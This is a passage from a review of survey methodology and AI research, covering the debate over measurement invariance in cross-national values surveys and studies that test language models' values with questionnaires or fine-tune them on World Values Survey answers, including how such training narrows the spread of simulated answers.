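Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) went further in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, arguing that many failures of invariance are an effect of arithmetic. They point out that rating scales have ends, so answers can't vary much in a country where nearly everyone answers near the same end. Suppose that in one country half the people say yes to one question and 3% say yes to another. Even if everyone in the 3% also says yes to the first question, the correlation between the two can't exceed 0.18. In a country where half say yes to each question, it can reach 1. The correlation can therefore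 differ between the two countries even if people understand the questions identically. In real data, average support for sexual freedom on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.03 in Bangladesh and 0.80 in Sweden.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied that statisticians already have methods for this. These methods treat each answer as a rough category of an underlying attitude, so people who all say no can still differ in how close they are to saying yes. Meuleman and colleagues also objected that Welzel's side had given too little theoretical justification for its view of what an index is.

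Their most serious objection is that a correlation between an index and an outside fact, such as democracy, supports the index only if its scores are already comparable between countries. For example, less educated respondents tend to agree more with survey statements. If less educated countries are also less democratic, an index made of agree-or-disagree statements could correlate with democracy because of this habit. The example doesn't fit the Inglehart–Welzel map very well, since most of the map's questions don't ask for agreement, but other shared distortions could have a similar effect.

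Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered in *Against the Mainstream* (2023) with a mathematical proof that differences in averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. A failed invariance test therefore need not mean that people understood the questions differently, though the proof can't show that they understood them the same way.

The statistical dispute rests on a disagreement about what the index is. For Meuleman and colleagues, a value exists in people's minds and causes their answers, as an infection causes both fever and a cough. Questions that measure the same value should then correlate, and in the same way in every country. Methodologists call such a measure reflective. Welzel's side regards the index as formative, which means that the researcher defines it by choosing its parts. Socio-economic status, the standard example, combines education, income and occupation, and it remains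 a sensible index in a country where educated people are poorly paid. Critics object that a formative index imposes the researcher's concept on respondents. Welzel replies that, by the same reasoning, medicine would have no right to define health.

Reflective and formative measures can both be legitimate, even within one survey. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* examined two sets of questions about democracy in 60 countries and treated one set as reflective and the other as formative. The support for sexual freedom index, made from the questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, is coherent among individuals as well as countries, with alphas of 0.80 and 0.85. It therefore depends less on the formative argument than the wider index of emancipative values does, although a high alpha doesn't establish scalar invariance.

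van Vlimmeren and colleagues accept indices like socio-economic status, but they argue that researchers still have to check each part. They grouped European countries by how answers to questions about family and gender were related, and found four groups in which people seemed to understand the questions differently. Some statements about gender roles even had opposite meanings. A researcher might count agreement that a job makes a woman independent as support for emancipation, while respondents in some countries do not connect the two in that way.

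Welzel's standard may be enough for a political scientist who wants to predict which countries will become more democratic. It is less useful to a developer deciding how a chatbot should discuss work and motherhood with a woman in Jordan. The developer needs to know what people there meant by their answers, which an accurate prediction of Jordan's political system doesn't show.

### When the respondent is a model

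Scoring a model also assumes that its answers are related to one another in the same way as people's. Researchers combine the answers to the two portraits for tradition because people who identify with one tend to identify with the other. The weights behind the Inglehart–Welzel map also come from patterns in human answers. If a model's answers follow other patterns, the formula still gives a score, but it doesn't mean what it would for a person.

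Welzel's defence doesn't automatically apply to models either. His index is credible because it predicts facts about countries. To defend a model's score in the same way, researchers would have to show separately that it predicts the advice the model gives.

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested whether six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, reproduce Schwartz's circle. They gave each model a 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each type of prompt and calculated how the 19 values correlated across the runs. They then drew a map that placed strongly correlated values close together, rotated it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and measured the remaining misfit. The human map came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

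With the questionnaire's ordinary instructions, the misfit was between 0.42 and 0.92, where 0 is a perfect match, and the circle did not appear. When Rozen and colleagues prompted the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as someone who obeys all rules and laws, the circle appeared and the misfit fell to between 0.10 and 0.23. The model rated the named value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the opposite values lowest. The researchers conclude that models can imitate a population of coherent people but can't be treated as individuals with coherent values of their own.

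The failure with ordinary instructions is not very surprising, because Schwartz's circle describes how people differ from each other, while repeated runs of one model with the same prompt differ only by chance. If a model gives nearly the same answers every time, there is hardly any variation from which to calculate a correlation.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) extended the successful method to seven downloadable models and the 40-item questionnaire. They told each model to be someone who greatly values power, for example, and added Schwartz's description of power. They used answers the models gave without a value prompt to represent the roughly 53% of people who have no single dominant value. The resulting maps scored 0.77 to 0.88 for similarity to the human map, where 1 is a perfect match.

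They also checked whether values predicted answers about behaviour, such as helping others and giving to charity, as they do in people. The pattern of these relationships correlated with the human pattern at 0.59 on average, but at only 0.42 when the models received a completed values questionnaire instead of a description of the value. The models were evidently worse at inferring a person's values from their answers than at following a direct description, which matters for personalising chatbots with questionnaires.

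These results show that models have learned how Schwartz's values relate to one another. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found signs of the same structure in a model's activations. The study identified a direction for each of the ten values, and the directions fell into clusters like Schwartz's four broad groups. But a model can learn this structure without holding any of the values. To find out whether the scores describe differences between models, researchers have to compare many models that answer without an assigned persona.

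Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, scored 50 models on 45 questionnaires about values, personality, emotions and other subjects. They gave each model one score per questionnaire and looked for patterns across the scores. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. Its correlation with the models' scores was above 0.50 in absolute value on 32 of the 45 questionnaires.

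This component partly captures how readily a model claims to have experiences. Models differed less on many of these questions when the prompt told them to answer as a typical human. The component was also related to social desirability, since models at one end agreed more with statements that make a good impression. GPT-5.4 Pro and Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, were at the two extremes, while the ordinary GPT-5.4 was near the middle. Human raters' judgements of what the questions were about explained only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly questions were related to the component.

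People also tend to give answers that make a good impression, so a large shared component isn't unique to models. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who compares models' Schwartz scores. A model trained to deny having feelings would probably rate a pleasure-loving person as nothing like itself, and so score low on hedonism, even if it readily recommends expensive holidays.

Models' answers can also fail to separate scales that human answers separate. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models stand in for survey respondents on four questionnaires, including ones about work performance and engagement at work. One check tested whether scales meant to measure different things could be told apart. Human answers failed it in 4 of 12 comparisons, while those from Mistral Large 3 and a version of Grok 4.1 failed in 11. Only one model, from the Qwen family, did as well as people.

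The same study shows why a high similarity score can mislead. On the engagement questionnaire, the structure of the models' answers matched the human structure at 0.86 on average, but random rearrangements of the answers averaged 0.76, and ten of the 37 models scored no higher than chance could explain. The work performance questionnaire kept its structure much better. A questionnaire that works on people may therefore not work on models, so researchers have to test each one.

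Some researchers have looked for the dimensions on which models differ, instead of borrowing human scales. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) found five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Risk-taking correlated at about 0.6 with Schwartz's values of self-direction and stimulation, and at −0.57 to −0.78 with tradition, conformity and security. This pattern closely resembles Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. Rationality, however, had no strong correlation with any of his values, so a Schwartz questionnaire would not measure it.

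Other evidence suggests that the rating format is partly to blame. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that human personality factors fit models' questionnaire answers poorly, but that measuring values in freely written text largely reproduced Schwartz's circle. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) also cites work that found low validity for a values test. If the circle appears in models' writing but not in their ratings, the problem is more with the questionnaire than with the idea that models express values.

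However, a coherent structure does not guarantee validity, and Welzel and Inglehart's argument on this point applies very well to models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for AI assistants. Its five factors were internally consistent and nearly identical when the researchers split the data in half. Yet the 25 models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same traits, with an average correlation of −0.07.

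*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares Schwartz's 21-item and 40-item questionnaires with real users' queries as ways of measuring the values that models express. Each query came with five possible responses, and 681 people had rated which values the responses expressed. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to give each response, and concluded that the questionnaires give a misleading picture of the values models express to users.

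## Training models on World Values Survey answers

If questionnaires are a poor guide to how a model treats its users, training it to give a country's answers may change little else. Researchers who train models on WVS data usually hope that the training will also affect other judgments, so that a model trained on Jordanians' answers would judge a rude message more as Jordanians do. Testing the model on more survey questions can't show whether this happens, so it matters what each study measured.

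### From 50 questions to a model for each culture

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the first popular methods. They chose 50 WVS questions on subjects such as religion, migration and security, and looked up the average answers for nine cultures, defined by language. For example, Jordan and Iraq represented Arabic culture, and Mexico and Argentina represented Spanish culture. Each question and its average answer became a training example. The answer to whether men make better political leaders than women was "disagree" for English and "strongly agree" for Arabic.

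To get more examples, the researchers paraphrased the questions and kept the answers. GPT-4 rewrote each question, and a program discarded any version whose meaning seemed too far from the original. Five rewrites of each of the 50 questions, with two sets of synonyms for each rewrite, produced 500 more questions. Fifty people rated a sample of the paraphrases 4.6 out of 5 for similarity to the originals. But one paraphrase changed the goal of making one's parents proud to bringing them "vanity".

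Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 model for each of the nine cultures, for about $6 a model. They tested the models on 59 datasets, mostly of online posts to be classified, for example as offensive, hateful or spam. The nine models beat ordinary GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average and performed about as well as GPT-4. A single model trained on all nine cultures gained a little over 4%. When they started from Llama 2 instead, the average gain was 2.2%.

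These tests measure something other than survey answers, so the claim is more ambitious than claiming a better fit to the WVS. It assumes that people's opinions are consistent with their behaviour. Li and colleagues support this assumption with a 1981 review by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna, which later critics of the method cite as evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour. The review argues that attitudes predict behaviour better when they come from direct experience.

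The fine-tuned models may also have scored higher because they usually gave a definite answer, while ordinary GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it couldn't judge a post without context. Giving definite answers more often would by itself raise a model's score on a classification test. Training on the 50 original questions had mixed effects and made the Korean results worse. Most of the improvement came after adding the paraphrases, which contain no new information about any culture.

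### Testing every adapted model on every culture

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models had learned anything specific to a culture. They used the same survey examples and the same kinds of posts, with Greek added as a tenth culture. They used LoRA to train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each culture, then tested every adapter on every culture's posts. If the Arabic adapter has learned something about Arab culture, it should judge Arabic posts better than the Korean adapter does.

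The score for each culture's posts is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when a model misses offensive posts and when it flags harmless ones. From these scores, Adilazuarda and colleagues calculated what they call cultural distinctiveness:

distinctiveness = average over all cultures of (own adapter's score ÷ best score by any adapter)

Here is an invented example with two cultures:

| | Arabic posts | Korean posts |
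|---|---|---|
| Arabic adapter | 30 | 45 |
| Korean adapter | 40 | 50 |

On Arabic posts, the Arabic adapter gets 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 of the best score. On Korean posts, the Korean adapter is the best, so it gets 1. Distinctiveness is the average of the two, 0.875. This is high even though the Korean adapter is better at both tasks and may simply be a better classifier. Two identical adapters would tie on everything and score a perfect 1. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the adapters have learned different cultures, though a low one is a bad sign.

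With survey data alone, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B (the one trained to follow users' requests) had a distinctiveness of 0.76, meaning that on each culture's posts, that culture's own adapter averaged 76% of the best adapter's score. Adapters tested on other cultures' posts averaged 72%, so training on the right culture's answers made hardly any difference. The Spanish adapter was the best on eight of the ten cultures' posts, including the Arabic, Bengali and German ones. On Arabic posts, the Arabic adapter's score was only 42% of the Spanish adapter's.

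Adilazuarda and colleagues then added examples from NormAd, a dataset that describes social norms and illustrates them with short stories. In one story, Elena texts a friend before visiting and asks whether she needs to leave by a certain time, and the question is whether this is socially acceptable. With these examples, Llama's distinctiveness rose to 0.89. They conclude that described norms preserve cultural differences better than survey answers do. But the ratio for adapters tested on other cultures also rose, to about 0.81, and only the Spanish adapter was the best on its own culture's posts. The norms made Llama better at judging offensive language, but most of that improvement was not specific to a culture.

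The table shows the results for the three instruction-tuned models. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects.

| Model | Training data | Offensive language (F1) | Distinctiveness | Unusable answers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.0 | – | 21.2% | 45.4 |
| | Survey | 28.0 | 0.76 | 10.8% | 42.8 |
| | Survey and norms | 40.9 | 0.89 | 8.9% | 50.4 |
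| Gemma 2 9B | None | 40.4 | – | 13.2% | – |
| | Survey | 39.2 | 0.81 | 0% | 45.3 |
| | Survey and norms | 40.0 | 0.83 | 5.9% | 55.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 49.1 | – | 9.4% | – |
| | Survey | 48.5 | 0.92 | 0% | 68.3 |
| | Survey and norms | 47.7 | 0.94 | 0% | 67.5 |

Survey training slightly lowered all three models' scores on offensive language, and only Llama improved much when norms were added. Qwen had the highest distinctiveness with survey data alone. But training barely changed its scores, so its ten adapters may have been similar enough that each came close to the best score everywhere.

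### Learning to answer in the right format

An answer was unusable if the model didn't classify the post. Llama, for instance, sometimes just repeated it. Survey training halved the share of unusable answers, presumably because the training examples consist of a question followed by a short answer. The version of Llama without instruction tuning had the most to learn about format, and it was the only model whose score rose with survey training, from 23.8 to 27.2. Its unusable answers fell from 20.1% to 14.7%, so at least part of its gain probably came from following instructions better. The instruction-tuned Llama's score fell even though it gave more usable answers, which suggests that its judgements got worse.

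Format also explains the strangest results on general knowledge. Training on norms alone cut Llama's MMLU score from 45.4 to 19.6, and Gemma scored 8.1 after the same training. But 72% of Llama's answers and 83% of Gemma's were unusable, so these scores are a poor measure of what the models know. Adilazuarda and colleagues describe the changes in MMLU scores as interference with factual knowledge, which is plausible for the small drop after survey training but not for these much larger drops.

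A single Llama adapter trained on all ten cultures' survey answers scored 34.6 on offensive language, compared with an average of 28.0 for the adapters trained on each culture separately. This is further evidence against cultural learning, because the amount of training seems to have mattered more than whose answers were used.

The test may also be a poor way to detect values. Some of the datasets are about spam, which has little to do with anyone's views on family or religion. Three of the six Korean datasets (AbuseEval, CADD and Waseem) were originally collections of English posts. A model could learn a good deal about Korean values without improving on these datasets. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a related problem in training data, where most synthetic examples resemble general cultural knowledge, which leaves a gap when people use the model for actual tasks.

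### Training on the groups a model gets most wrong

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) used the World Values Survey to study whether training a model on some questions improves its answers to another. They tested three models on the question about the importance of God, using 63 personas that combined a country (China, Slovakia or the United States) with a sex, an age group and a level of education. Each model answered 100 times per persona. They measured error as the distance between the model's answers and those of real respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

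No model did best on its home country. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B did worst on Chinese personas, with an error of 0.436, because it gave fairly religious answers for a population in which 52% choose the lowest rating. Wave 7 has no Polish data, so Slovaks served as the home population for Bielik, a Polish model.

The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik on the five personas it got most wrong, all of them American. The training examples gave each group's most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. Training took less than 15 minutes and reduced the error on the question about God by an average of 16.8% for the five personas. Czolgowski and Iyasele take this as evidence that the model learned patterns that carry over between subjects.

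The results for the other personas make this doubtful. Bielik had apparently learned to give higher ratings for everyone. Its error fell by 10% for Slovaks, whose average rating for God (6.4) is close to the American one (6.7), but rose by 50% for the Chinese personas, whose average is 2.8. After training, the five personas with the largest errors were all older Chinese people.

Qwen's results support this interpretation. It was trained on examples from five Chinese personas, so its ratings for God should have fallen. Instead, its error grew for four of those five personas, in at least one case because the ratings rose even higher, and shrank for most of the American personas. With only one test question, a general shift towards higher numbers can easily be mistaken for cultural learning. Fine-tuning on WVS answers can also make a model's answers less varied, as *Aligned but Flattened* (2026)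 and *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) report.

### Searching for a prompt without words

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) used Hofstede's questionnaire instead of the WVS in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*. They left the model itself unchanged and put a soft prompt in front of the ordinary prompt. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such lists, ten in this case, that need not correspond to any words.

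Ordinary training adjusts a model after each answer, but a Hofstede score exists only once the model has completed the questionnaire. They therefore used a search modelled on evolution:

1. Start with seven candidate soft prompts.
2. Have the model answer the VSM 2013 with each one, and calculate its six scores.
3. Compare these with the target country's published scores.
4. Combine and alter the candidates, favouring those with the smallest errors, and repeat for up to 50 rounds.

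A search took about a day on one processor. The soft prompts reduced the error in 15 of the 16 combinations of four small models and four countries. For Saudi Arabia, one Llama model's average error fell from 37 points to 8. This shows that the search works, but the VSM 2013 works so poorly on people that a lower error on it doesn't show that the model has become more Saudi.

The researchers also tested the soft prompts on WVS dimensions that the search had not used. Ordinary prompts containing handwritten examples of a country's culture gave smaller errors than the soft prompts in 9 of the 16 cases. The soft prompts ranked the countries more accurately in 12 of the 16, though a ranking of only four countries is a rough measure.

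To test the soft prompts outside surveys, Masoud and colleagues had three OpenAI models compare answers to 30 prompts per country, a third of them about concrete scenarios. The models usually judged answers produced with a soft prompt to be more culturally appropriate than those produced without one. But the researchers also tried 15 search settings for China, and the one that came closest to China's Hofstede scores, and tied for the smallest WVS error, got 10 out of 100 from the judges, while the others got between 62 and 80. This shows that a close match to two surveys can go with answers that the judges nearly always rejected, though one bad setting doesn't prove that survey fit and good answers conflict in general. No Chinese or Saudi people took part in the judging.

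### Turning a local survey into scenarios

Another option is to use a survey only to choose the values, then train the model on concrete situations. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English. Its questions came from the WVS, Hofstede's questionnaire and local values suggested by language models. It kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed, including hospitality, modesty and patriotism.

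GPT-5 mini then turned 46,717 Sri Lankan news reports into about 150,000 short scenarios, each paired with one of the values and an explanation of how the situation supports it. The researchers trained three models on most of these scenarios, mixed with 50,000 general examples in Sinhala. The test contains 1,000 questions in English and Sinhala. For each question, a model must decide which of two statements is justifiable, or whether both or neither are.

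| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unusable before | Unusable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters trained | 61% | 86% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 65% | 74% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73% | 57% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If unusable answers counted as wrong, both Qwen models got about 75% of their usable answers right before training. The larger model still got about 75% right afterwards, so its whole gain came from answering in the required format. The smaller model rose to 86%, so its judgements improved. But Muthugala and colleagues did not report a version trained only on the general Sinhala examples, so better Sinhala could be part of the reason.

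Gemma 4 31B scored 95% without any of this training. Many of the 40 values are ones that people in most countries would endorse, and asking for Sri Lankan rather than universal values in the prompt made little difference. The test is much closer than a questionnaire to the judgements users ask for, but a high score doesn't require much knowledge of Sri Lanka.

### Models built for a region

Companies and universities in several countries have built models for their own languages, sometimes promising that the models will also understand the local culture. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six such models from India with six general ones on survey questions and other tasks. None of the Indian models was trained on survey answers the way CultureLLM was, so the study tests whether training in local languages brings a model closer to local values.

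When the prompt named no country, all six Indian models were farther from India on the Inglehart–Welzel map than the United States was. On 94 opinion questions selected from those where Indians and Americans differ, three of the models leaned significantly towards American opinion and the other three towards neither country. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians answered "very good". Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, compared with the 63% of Americans who chose it.

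Sarvam-M, a further-trained version of the French model Mistral 3.1, also did worse than Mistral on Indian customs and etiquette. It answered 79% of the questions about customs correctly, compared with Mistral's 81%. On 29 stories about etiquette, it was right 35% of the time, close to guessing, while Mistral was right 61% of the time. In one story, a guest in India passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral's answer identified the mistake and Sarvam-M's did not. Agarwal and colleagues counted unusable answers as wrong, so some of the difference may again be due to format.

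Their writing experiment doesn't have this problem. They asked 115 Indians to write short texts, including essays about their favourite food, festival and public figure. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unaided ones than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.575 against 0.559, where 1 means identical). For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue.

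Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but the descriptions stayed generic, with food full of "spices that tell a story". Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Several of the Indian models learned to follow instructions largely from English examples machine-translated into Hindi, which gave them much more opportunity to learn the language than the culture.

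## Differences within countries and how models lose them

Most of the methods described so far are designed to match a country's average answer. But people in the same country differ a great deal, and a model can match their average while losing most of those differences.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that measured values with Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one, covering 32 countries and regions. On Hofstede's four original dimensions, 16–21% of the variation was between countries and the rest was within them. They also cite a much lower figure from Hofstede himself, who reported in 1980 that country accounted for 4.2% of the variation in IBM employees' answers.

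Both figures can be right because they describe different things. Hofstede's is a share of the variation between individuals. Taras and colleagues worked with the averages of whole samples, such as a group of Indian students or Brazilian managers, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. In this invented example, the variation between individuals adds up to 100 units:

| Source of variation | Individuals' answers | Averages of large samples |
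|---|---|---|
| Between countries | 4 | 4 |
| Between groups in the same country | 16 | 16 |
| Between individuals in the same group | 80 | about 0 |
| Country's share of the total | 4% | 20% |

The 80% figure therefore understates how much individuals within a country differ, but it may overstate how much groups differ, because studies of the same country also vary in year and method. Taras and colleagues merged some countries, including all the Arab ones, into regions, so differences between those countries count as differences within a region.

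Some other ways of grouping the samples worked better than country. Seven broad occupations accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, and for more of the variation in individualism than country did. Taras and colleagues suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They also report that grouping the samples by economic freedom or corruption works better than grouping them by country. But both are characteristics of countries, so this is weaker evidence against comparing nations.

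Hofstede warned against using national averages to judge individuals, an error known as the ecological fallacy. For example, Guatemala scores much higher than the United States on power distance, so a developer might assume that a Guatemalan woman accepts hierarchy more than an American would, and have a chatbot advise her to defer to her boss.

A rough calculation shows how unreliable such assumptions are. It compares a random person from a country one standard deviation above the average country on some value with a random person from a country one standard deviation below it. If answers follow a bell curve and country accounts for 4.2% of the variation, the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

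### What national averages are good for

National averages can be very reliable even with the same 4.2%. If researchers survey 1,000 people in each country, about 98% of the variation between the measured averages reflects real differences in how people in those countries answer. With 100 people per country, the figure is still about 81%. Countries can therefore keep stable positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map even though their people disagree widely.

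Beugelsdijk, Kostova and Roth (2017), in *An overview of Hofstede-inspired country-level culture research in international business since 2006*, use this kind of distinction to defend research on countries. They agree that equating country with culture is too simple, but they think it would be a mistake to abandon the country as a unit. A company deciding where to open a subsidiary, for example, needs to compare countries. Hofstede meant his model only for comparing nations, so the finding that it describes individuals poorly doesn't contradict him, but it does count against using his scores to personalise a chatbot.

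Countries also differ in how much their people disagree. Beugelsdijk and colleagues compared the spread of Schwartz's values within countries with a measure of cultural tightness, meaning how strictly a society enforces its norms. The correlation was −0.58, so people in stricter societies tend to have more similar values. A model that gives every country the same narrow range of answers also loses this difference between countries. Hofstede's published scores can't correct this because they contain only averages.

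### Measuring the lost spread

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Rojin Ziaei measured how much of people's disagreement remains when models answer survey questions in their place. The test used 10,000 answers from twelve countries in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. For each answer, a model read a description of the respondent in about 60 words and then answered the same question. The description gave the person's age, sex, country and religion, how trusting and socially active they were, and roughly where they stood on the two axes of the map. The six questions included ones about confidence in the government and whether homosexuality is justifiable.

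Ziaei compared the models' answers with people's using a ratio that can be called spread retention:

spread retention = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

Suppose five people answer 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and a model playing them answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The standard deviations are 2.83 and 1.41, so spread retention is 0.50. A good simulation also needs accuracy, because a model that answered 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 would keep the full spread but be wrong about four of the five people.

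Ziaei followed one model through post-training, which turns a system that only continues text into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI made its Tulu 3 assistant from Meta's Llama 3.1 in three stages and released the model after each. Ziaei then fine-tuned the second-stage version on answers to 15 other WVS questions, training it to prefer each respondent's own answer to someone else's. The table shows spread retention averaged over questions and countries. The Western countries are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and the others are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

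| Version of the model | Correct answers | Spread retention | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After example conversations | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Second-stage version with survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

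The first stage halved the spread and added less than one percentage point of accuracy. Some of the original spread was probably noise, since the model's answers were more varied than people's and its average error was larger than after the first stage. The original model also needed a different prompt because it couldn't follow chat instructions, which may explain part of the fall in spread. But the gap between Western and other countries also appeared at this stage, and it was at least 0.20 for every other post-trained model except the Qwen models, which showed almost no gap.

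The survey-trained version was the most accurate of the 16 models tested, at 57.9%, but always guessing the most common answer to each question gives 52.6%. Ten of the 11 models without survey training scored below this baseline. Guessing the most common answer in each country gives 63.2%, although this method has an advantage because it is based on the same answers it is tested on.

For Nigeria, the survey-trained model kept only 11% of the spread in people's answers, compared with 70–87% for the Western countries. Its accuracy for Nigeria was 60.9%, higher than for any Western country, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Britain's 87%, the highest Western figure, is somewhat inflated because interviewers there did not ask whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The model answered "never" to that question for all 1,544 respondents in the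 other 11 countries. If the question were counted as zero for Britain, its figure would be about 73%. Kenyans' average answer to the same question was 3.44 out of 10, so the model's uniform answers hide a disagreement that anyone working on domestic violence would need to know about.

### Why full spread retention is out of reach

People who fit the same description still disagree, so a model that gives one best guess per description can't reproduce the full spread of answers. Ziaei estimated that a perfect such model, giving the average answer of everyone who fits the description, would keep only about 31% of the spread. The survey-trained model kept 50% overall, which is not in itself a sign of failure. Its answers varied about twice as much as the descriptions justified in the Western countries, but less than they justified in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya.

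Even those three low figures could have an innocent explanation. If most Nigerians in every demographic group say that homosexuality is never justifiable, then that is the most accurate single answer for each group. A model could give it every time while still assigning sensible probabilities to the other answers.

Ziaei's temperature experiment makes this explanation unlikely. At a temperature of 1, a model gives each answer as often as the probability it assigns to that answer. If it assigned 60% to one answer and 40% to another, about 40% of its answers would differ from its first choice. Only 3.7% of the survey-trained model's answers did, so it was assigning about 96% to its first choice on average, although that choice was right only 58% of the time. The model was overconfident, and raising the temperature within the range tested could not make it produce answers to which it gave almost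 no probability.

Ziaei tried several other remedies:

| Remedy | Model | Spread retention | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 1 | Survey-trained Tulu 3 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 57.9% → 57.9% |
| Reward for correct answers | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.73 → 0.70 | 38.4% → 38.6% |
| Reward for answers common in the country | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.73 → 0.21 | 38.4% → 47.5% |
| About 5% of answers taken from a small Qwen model | Survey-trained Tulu 3 | 0.51 → 0.62 | 58.3% → 57.0% |
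| Prompt to answer as a randomly chosen person | GPT-4o | 0.61 → 0.68 | 51.2% → 45.2% |
| Prompt for percentages, then a random draw from them | GPT-4o | 0.61 → 1.34 | 51.2% → 39.5% |

Rewarding common answers backfired because the model maximises its reward by always giving the most common one. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, "yes" gets the full reward and "no" gets two-thirds of it. Mixing in answers from the Qwen model helped a little, raising Nigeria's figure from 0.13 to 0.36 on the answers set aside for this test. But the Qwen model was right only 39% of the time, so some of the recovered spread in answers is error.

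Asking for percentages restored the most spread, which fits the earlier evidence that models estimate distributions better than they simulate them. But it produced too much spread. On the importance of family, where almost everyone agrees, GPT-4o's answers were twice as spread out as people's. Part of the lost accuracy is unavoidable. In a population that splits 60–40, always giving the majority answer is right 60% of the time, while drawing answers in the correct proportions is right only 52% of the time.

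### One answer for every country

Training a model on survey answers can also erase the differences between countries that it is supposed to teach. *Aligned but Flattened* reports an experiment in which six small models were each fine-tuned on answers from 14 countries. The researchers measured alignment by how closely each model's answers matched those of the respondents it was playing, with partial credit for near misses. They measured diversity by how much the answers differed between personas from different countries.

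Alignment rose for all six models, by up to 11.9 points out of 100, while diversity fell sharply. The ranges below cover these models and two versions of the training data, one of which left out the United States and Australia.

| Measure | People | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 37.9 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 |
| Answers that match people's commonest choice | 50% | 39–42% | 46–58% |
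| Different options used per question | 3.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 |

Much of the human score of 37.9 is ordinary disagreement between individuals, since two people from the same country would often give different answers too, so it is too high a target for a model meant only to capture cultural differences. But one version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5, which means that a Nigerian persona and a New Zealand persona gave practically the same answers. Its alignment had still risen by about two points, and that gain can hardly come from better knowledge of either country.

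The models' shared answer was not always the most common one among respondents. 53.8% of respondents said they trust people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. The researchers suggest that models default to an option close to many people's answers. That doesn't explain this result, because "somewhat" was even closer to people's answers. When more than half of respondents choose an option, always giving that option scores highest, even if near misses earn partial credit.

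### Losing the ability to switch sides

A narrow range of answers would matter less if users could easily ask for a different view. Since most disagreement about values is within countries, many users will want advice that doesn't fit their country's average. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a model trained towards one side of a value can still take the other side.

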